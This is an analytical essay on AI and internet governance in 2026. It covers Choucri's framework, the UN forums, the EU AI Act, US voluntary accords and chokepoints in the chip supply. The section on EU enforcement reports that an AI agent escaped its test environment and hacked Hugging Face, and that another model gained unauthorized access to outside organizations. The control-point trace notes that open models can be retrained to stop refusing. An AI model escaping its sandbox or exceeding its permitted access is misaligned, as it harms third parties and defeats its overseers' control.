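The UN's work on how states themselves should behave online has taken longer still. Russia raised the subject in 1998, and the first of several expert groups met in 2004. In 2013 the experts agreed that international law applies in cyberspace. In 2015 they agreed on 11 voluntary norms, including that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure or attack each other's emergency response teams. Talks collapsed in 2017 and recovered in 2021. In July 2025 a working group open to all UN members agreed to create a permanent forum, due to start in 2026.

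Twenty-seven years is a long time to wait for a forum, but the norms have not gone out of date, because they don't depend on particular software. Their weakness is that states can ignore them, and quicker drafting would not have changed that. A Russian expert helped to agree the norms. In December 2015, five months after the experts' report, hackers cut off electricity to parts of Ukraine, and US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

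As part of the project behind the book, Roger Hurwitz and Jesse Sowell considered whether cyberspace already has norms, and distinguished norms for running the internet from norms for conduct on it. The UN's 11 norms concern the conduct of states, so progress on them is not evidence that states are gaining control of how the internet runs.

### Four possible futures

Choucri's 2015 report sketches four futures, which differ in whether states or private bodies hold authority and whether relations tend towards conflict or cooperation. If states held authority and cooperated, treaties would set most of the rules. If states held authority but were in conflict, they would probably run national networks behind filters and attack each other's systems. If private bodies held authority and cooperated, the result would resemble the internet's early decades, when engineers and companies settled standards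 among themselves. If private bodies were in conflict, rival companies might divide users between incompatible systems.

The chapter 1 excerpt says that models of this kind can't predict the future, only help to explain "the range of realistic options". The scheme also leaves out whether the internet will stay relatively open or become more compartmentalized, as in China, a question Choucri told MIT News was underneath all the issues. States could cooperate either to keep the internet open or to close it.

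The four futures are more useful for judging one issue at a time than the internet as a whole, because different issues already fit different futures. Companies and engineers still manage domain names, mostly by cooperating. Cybercrime has moved towards cooperation between states, while the attack on Ukraine's electricity supply fits the future of state authority and conflict.

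## How the framing applies to AI

Choucri gave her fullest account of AI and the dilemma after the book, in her March 2024 essay. She predicts that AI will make the dilemma "far more pronounced and consequential". She thinks AI is spreading so widely that it is becoming "more akin to household appliances than to critical infrastructure". Open-weight models add to the problem because their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the models. Choucri thinks this gives lone inventors, as well as organizations, "near-unrestricted license" to build what they like.

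She calls the usual remedies, such as a pause in AI development or laws against particular uses, "far from adequate". At a minimum, she wants the leading companies to publish basic protocols for accountability and transparency, so the public can assess how they develop and deploy AI.

A published protocol might restrain a large company, but it does nothing about a lone inventor who has already downloaded a model. A pause would at least limit what future open models can do, so it deserves a longer rebuttal than her single sentence. Her comparison with appliances is also less gloomy than she intends, because governments regulate appliances fairly well by holding manufacturers to safety standards before their products go on sale. Open models are harder to regulate because users can modify them at home.

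Clark is more hopeful about timing. In *AI and the Internet with MIT CSAIL Senior Research Scientist David Clark* (Woods, 2026), he said that people started discussing rules for the internet 15 or 20 years too late, and that the discussion about AI has begun much sooner. In a second interview a few months later, *What the Internet Can Teach Us About AI* (Woods, 2026), he said that governments now act within "a small number of years" instead of decades. He thinks they learned from coming late to the internet. If he is right, the lag is partly a mistake that governments can correct rather than a fixed feature of the state system.

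He worries more about who will use AI first. It will serve "whoever has the power to turn it on", which for now means technology giants and successful start-ups. This concern is close to Choucri's point about private authority, but it would apply even if governments acted quickly.

### The AI International Accord

Before the essay, Choucri drafted a framework for a worldwide agreement on AI. The Boston Global Forum, a think tank, and its Michael Dukakis Institute sponsored the project. According to the institute, she was due to present version 1.0 in April 2021. MIT issued a working paper on the framework in 2022.

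The accord Choucri proposes in *Framework for AI Global Accord* would include six groups: citizens, governments, companies, civil society, AI innovators and analysts of ethics. Choucri insists that none can be left out. It isn't obvious how a citizen or an ethicist would join, or whom their agreement would bind.

Members would accept the principles of fairness and justice, responsibility for decisions, precaution, and ethics. The text refers to five principles but lists only these four. They are so general that a company could probably accept all four without changing a product. The principle of precaution, for instance, "does not push for regulation" but supports exploring the unknown with care.

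Choucri takes the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, as models for her accord. Both set specific legal duties that national authorities enforce. Her accord would instead be a consensus among many kinds of member, with a code of ethics, a monitoring system, certificates for AI assistants, a scientific committee and a World Alliance for Digital Governance to enforce the accord. A 2021 plan from the Michael Dukakis Institute also mentions sanctions against governments, businesses and non-profits that break the rules. But an alliance can't impose sanctions on a government that hasn't accepted its authority, and the plan gives governments little reason to accept it.

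The sponsors wanted to win over the United States, Japan, Australia, India and the EU first, then the OECD countries, then the UN, and finally Russia and China. They planned to announce the accord on 12 December 2021. At their symposium that day, Choucri was still proposing that somebody nominate a negotiating team, according to Boston Global Forum's *Professor Nazli Choucri speaks about the Declaration of Action* (2022). In May 2023, the Boston Global Forum (2023) promised that it "will act to build" the accord, which no government appears to have adopted.

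The Boston Global Forum found other uses for the work. Its *Shared Framework for Global Governance AI Assistants and ChatGPT* (2023) reuses Choucri's principles almost word for word, but applies them to an alliance of democracies. Its *US, Britain, and EU Sign First International AI Treaty* (2024) presented the Council of Europe's AI convention as partly the result of a conference the Forum had co-hosted, though this is the Forum's own account of its influence. The convention goes further than the accord because it places legal obligations on states that ratify it, as GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) explains. States negotiated it in roughly two years, much faster than the UN's cybercrime treaty.

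By July 2026 the sponsors had shifted their emphasis away from an accord that leaves nobody out. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *From Ankara to Boston* argues that somebody will inevitably have concentrated power over the most advanced AI, and that the American political order is the safest place for that power.

Choucri improves on the simple version of the dilemma by saying that regulations should not change as fast as technology, because "that would create chaos". A difference in speed is therefore not a failure in itself.

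### One request, two kinds of model

Control point analysis can show how much difference an open model makes. The illustrative traces below use Clark's method but are not his own examples. Suppose someone asks a writing app for an email that looks as if it comes from a bank. The app sends the request to a model that the model's developer hosts.

1. **The app.** Its maker can refuse the request, record it, add instructions to it or send it to a different model. The user can switch to another app.
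2. **The network.** The user's internet provider can block the service. If the connection is encrypted, the provider can't read the request.
3. **The developer's service.** The developer can check the account, screen the request, screen the answer and keep a record of both. It can close the account, and it can alter or withdraw the model for every user at once.
4. **The model.** The developer trained it earlier to refuse some requests. Like the designers of email headers, the developer used this power long before the user typed anything.
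5. **The cloud provider.** If the developer rents its computers, their owner can end the contract. That would stop far more than one email, so it is a blunt instrument.
6. **The chip supplier.** It sold the chips months or years ago and plays no part in this request. It can only refuse to sell more.

The chip supplier, like the undersea cable, comes from a list of the system's parts and not from following the request.

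Now suppose that the user downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer.

| Actor | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| App maker | Refuse, record or redirect the request | Little, since the user can choose or write the software |
| Internet provider | Block the service | Block the download, but not later use |
| Developer | Screen, record, close the account, withdraw the model | Decide what to train and whether to publish |
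| Download site | Not involved | Remove its copy |
| Cloud provider | Cut off the developer | Not involved |
| Chip supplier | Refuse future sales | Refuse future sales |

The largest loss is at step 3, where the developer could have noticed a pattern of abuse and acted on it. The model may still refuse because it keeps its training, but a skilled user can retrain it to stop refusing. Removing the file from a download site does little once other people have copies.

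Publishing a model doesn't always eliminate the control points. The largest open-weight models need more computing power than most people own, so many users rent computing power or use a company that runs the model for them. That company can screen requests and close accounts much as the original developer could. Choucri's "near-unrestricted license" therefore fits best when users run the model themselves.

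A phishing email written by an AI model still has to reach a victim, and the remedies in the phishing grid, such as mail filters and browser warnings, work the same way whichever model wrote it. These remedies help much less against a harm that doesn't need to pass through anyone else's system.

Research from 2026 supports including the chips and data centres, but at the scale of countries rather than single requests. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a report by the UN's scientific panel on AI, which found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. The figures don't cover small models on personal computers, where the trace shows the fewest points of control.

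### Europe's powers, and the agents that escaped

The European Union is the best place to test the claim that states can't keep up, because it has the most ambitious AI law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce those rules by demanding information, evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining their developers.

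These powers came five years after the proposal, about as long as the UN took to agree its cybercrime treaty. But the Commission began using them within weeks. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, the Commission's AI Office asked for more information after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

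On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. It could open formal investigations that month, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at all. Some argue that an exemption for research covers the tests. The Act excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks out of a simulation fits neither description well, because its developer was running a laboratory test but the victims were real. The answer may also depend on whether the model was already on sale.

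This is the strongest evidence for lag among the 2026 cases. The exclusion assumes that an unreleased product can't do much harm to outsiders, which was reasonable for older products but is unsafe for agents that can hack. The law became outdated because one of its boundaries depended on when a product reached customers, not because AI improved in general.

Older laws can also be hard to apply to AI agents. The Budapest Convention covers breaking into a computer only when the act is intentional. If an agent breaks in while pursuing a task and nobody at the company meant it to, prosecutors would struggle to identify anyone who committed the offence. Clark raises the same problem when he asks how people will identify AI agents and whether someone harmed by one can sue.

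In 2026 Europe also postponed the Act's obligations for "high-risk" systems by 16 months. The rules already existed, so Europe chose this delay rather than failing to keep up.

### A forum for every state

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The idea goes back to the Global Digital Compact, which states adopted at the 2024 Summit of the Future. Choucri had hoped that the summit would move towards an accord, but it produced a forum for discussion instead.

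More than 1,500 written submissions preceded the session. Tanner and colleagues report that governments gave first priority to building countries' own capacity to use AI, while most other groups put safety first. The 40-member scientific panel presented its findings but declined to recommend policies because its chairs feared that recommendations would politicize the evidence.

The forum's next session, the only one left under its current mandate, is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) predicts that the session will work towards common understandings, and notes that universal membership makes the forum legitimate but also makes agreement harder.

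The panel also provides a rate of change, which the project behind the book lacked. It found that the software tasks AI agents can handle double in size every four to seven months. If that continued, the tasks would grow roughly three- to sixfold between the first session and the second, and delegates who start from the evidence presented in Geneva would be discussing much weaker systems than those in use. This doesn't prove that the forum is failing, since its job is to find common ground, not to approve each new model.

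Rival groups are forming outside the UN. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI growth. The next month, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. In her accord framework, Choucri urged states to act before disagreements hardened into "lines in the sand", which are now harder to avoid.

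### What the companies promised in Washington

The United States relies much more on the companies themselves. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order rules out compulsory licences. In August, companies agreed to a framework for these reviews, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the public would not see it for now. Choucri, by contrast, had asked for protocols that anyone could examine.

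On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. They cover internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by company boards. The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

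The auditors have no deadline. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, but the law specifies what those auditors have to check. In this case each company will write its own internal standards, so an audit can only be as demanding as the company makes them.

The accord's signatories include the leading American developers and the main supplier of AI chips. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud providers, are not among them, so the accord leaves gaps at step 5 of the trace. It also does nothing about someone running a downloaded model, although it could influence whether a signatory publishes one.

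The accord supports Choucri's claim that governments depend on companies to make the rules, but it gives weaker support to her explanation that companies step in because states can't act. The US government had enough influence to bring the companies to the White House and set their deadlines, and it chose not to make the commitments binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering giving them legal force. If it does, the accord would look more like an early version of a regulation than an example of private authority.

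### Scarce hardware

A government that wants to influence the strongest AI models has fewer actors to deal with than one that wants to influence the internet. Clark counts 77,000 separately run networks on the internet, and anyone can set up a web server. The strongest AI models come from a few firms, which train them in data centres that governments can locate, using large numbers of advanced chips that very few companies can make. In 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nobody could control web pages by restricting a comparable input.

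States are also organizing to secure supply chains. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative covering chips and rare earths, had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026, though its declaration is not binding.

Clark sees less concentration at the user level. He doesn't think AI is a "tippy" market, one where a single company gets all the users, because one person can use Claude and another Gemini and they can still communicate with each other. Users therefore have alternatives, but the competing developers still depend on the same few chip suppliers.

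Hardware controls work slowly and mainly affect models that don't exist yet. A government can limit the chips available for the next training run, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Choucri's image of the household appliance therefore fits the use of small open models fairly well, but it is a poor fit for the development of the strongest models.

Scarce hardware strengthens some states more than others. By the UN panel's figures, the United States and China have nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so most governments have little hardware to withhold. The EU has power over American developers mainly because its market is large. A small country that threatened to close its market would have much less effect.
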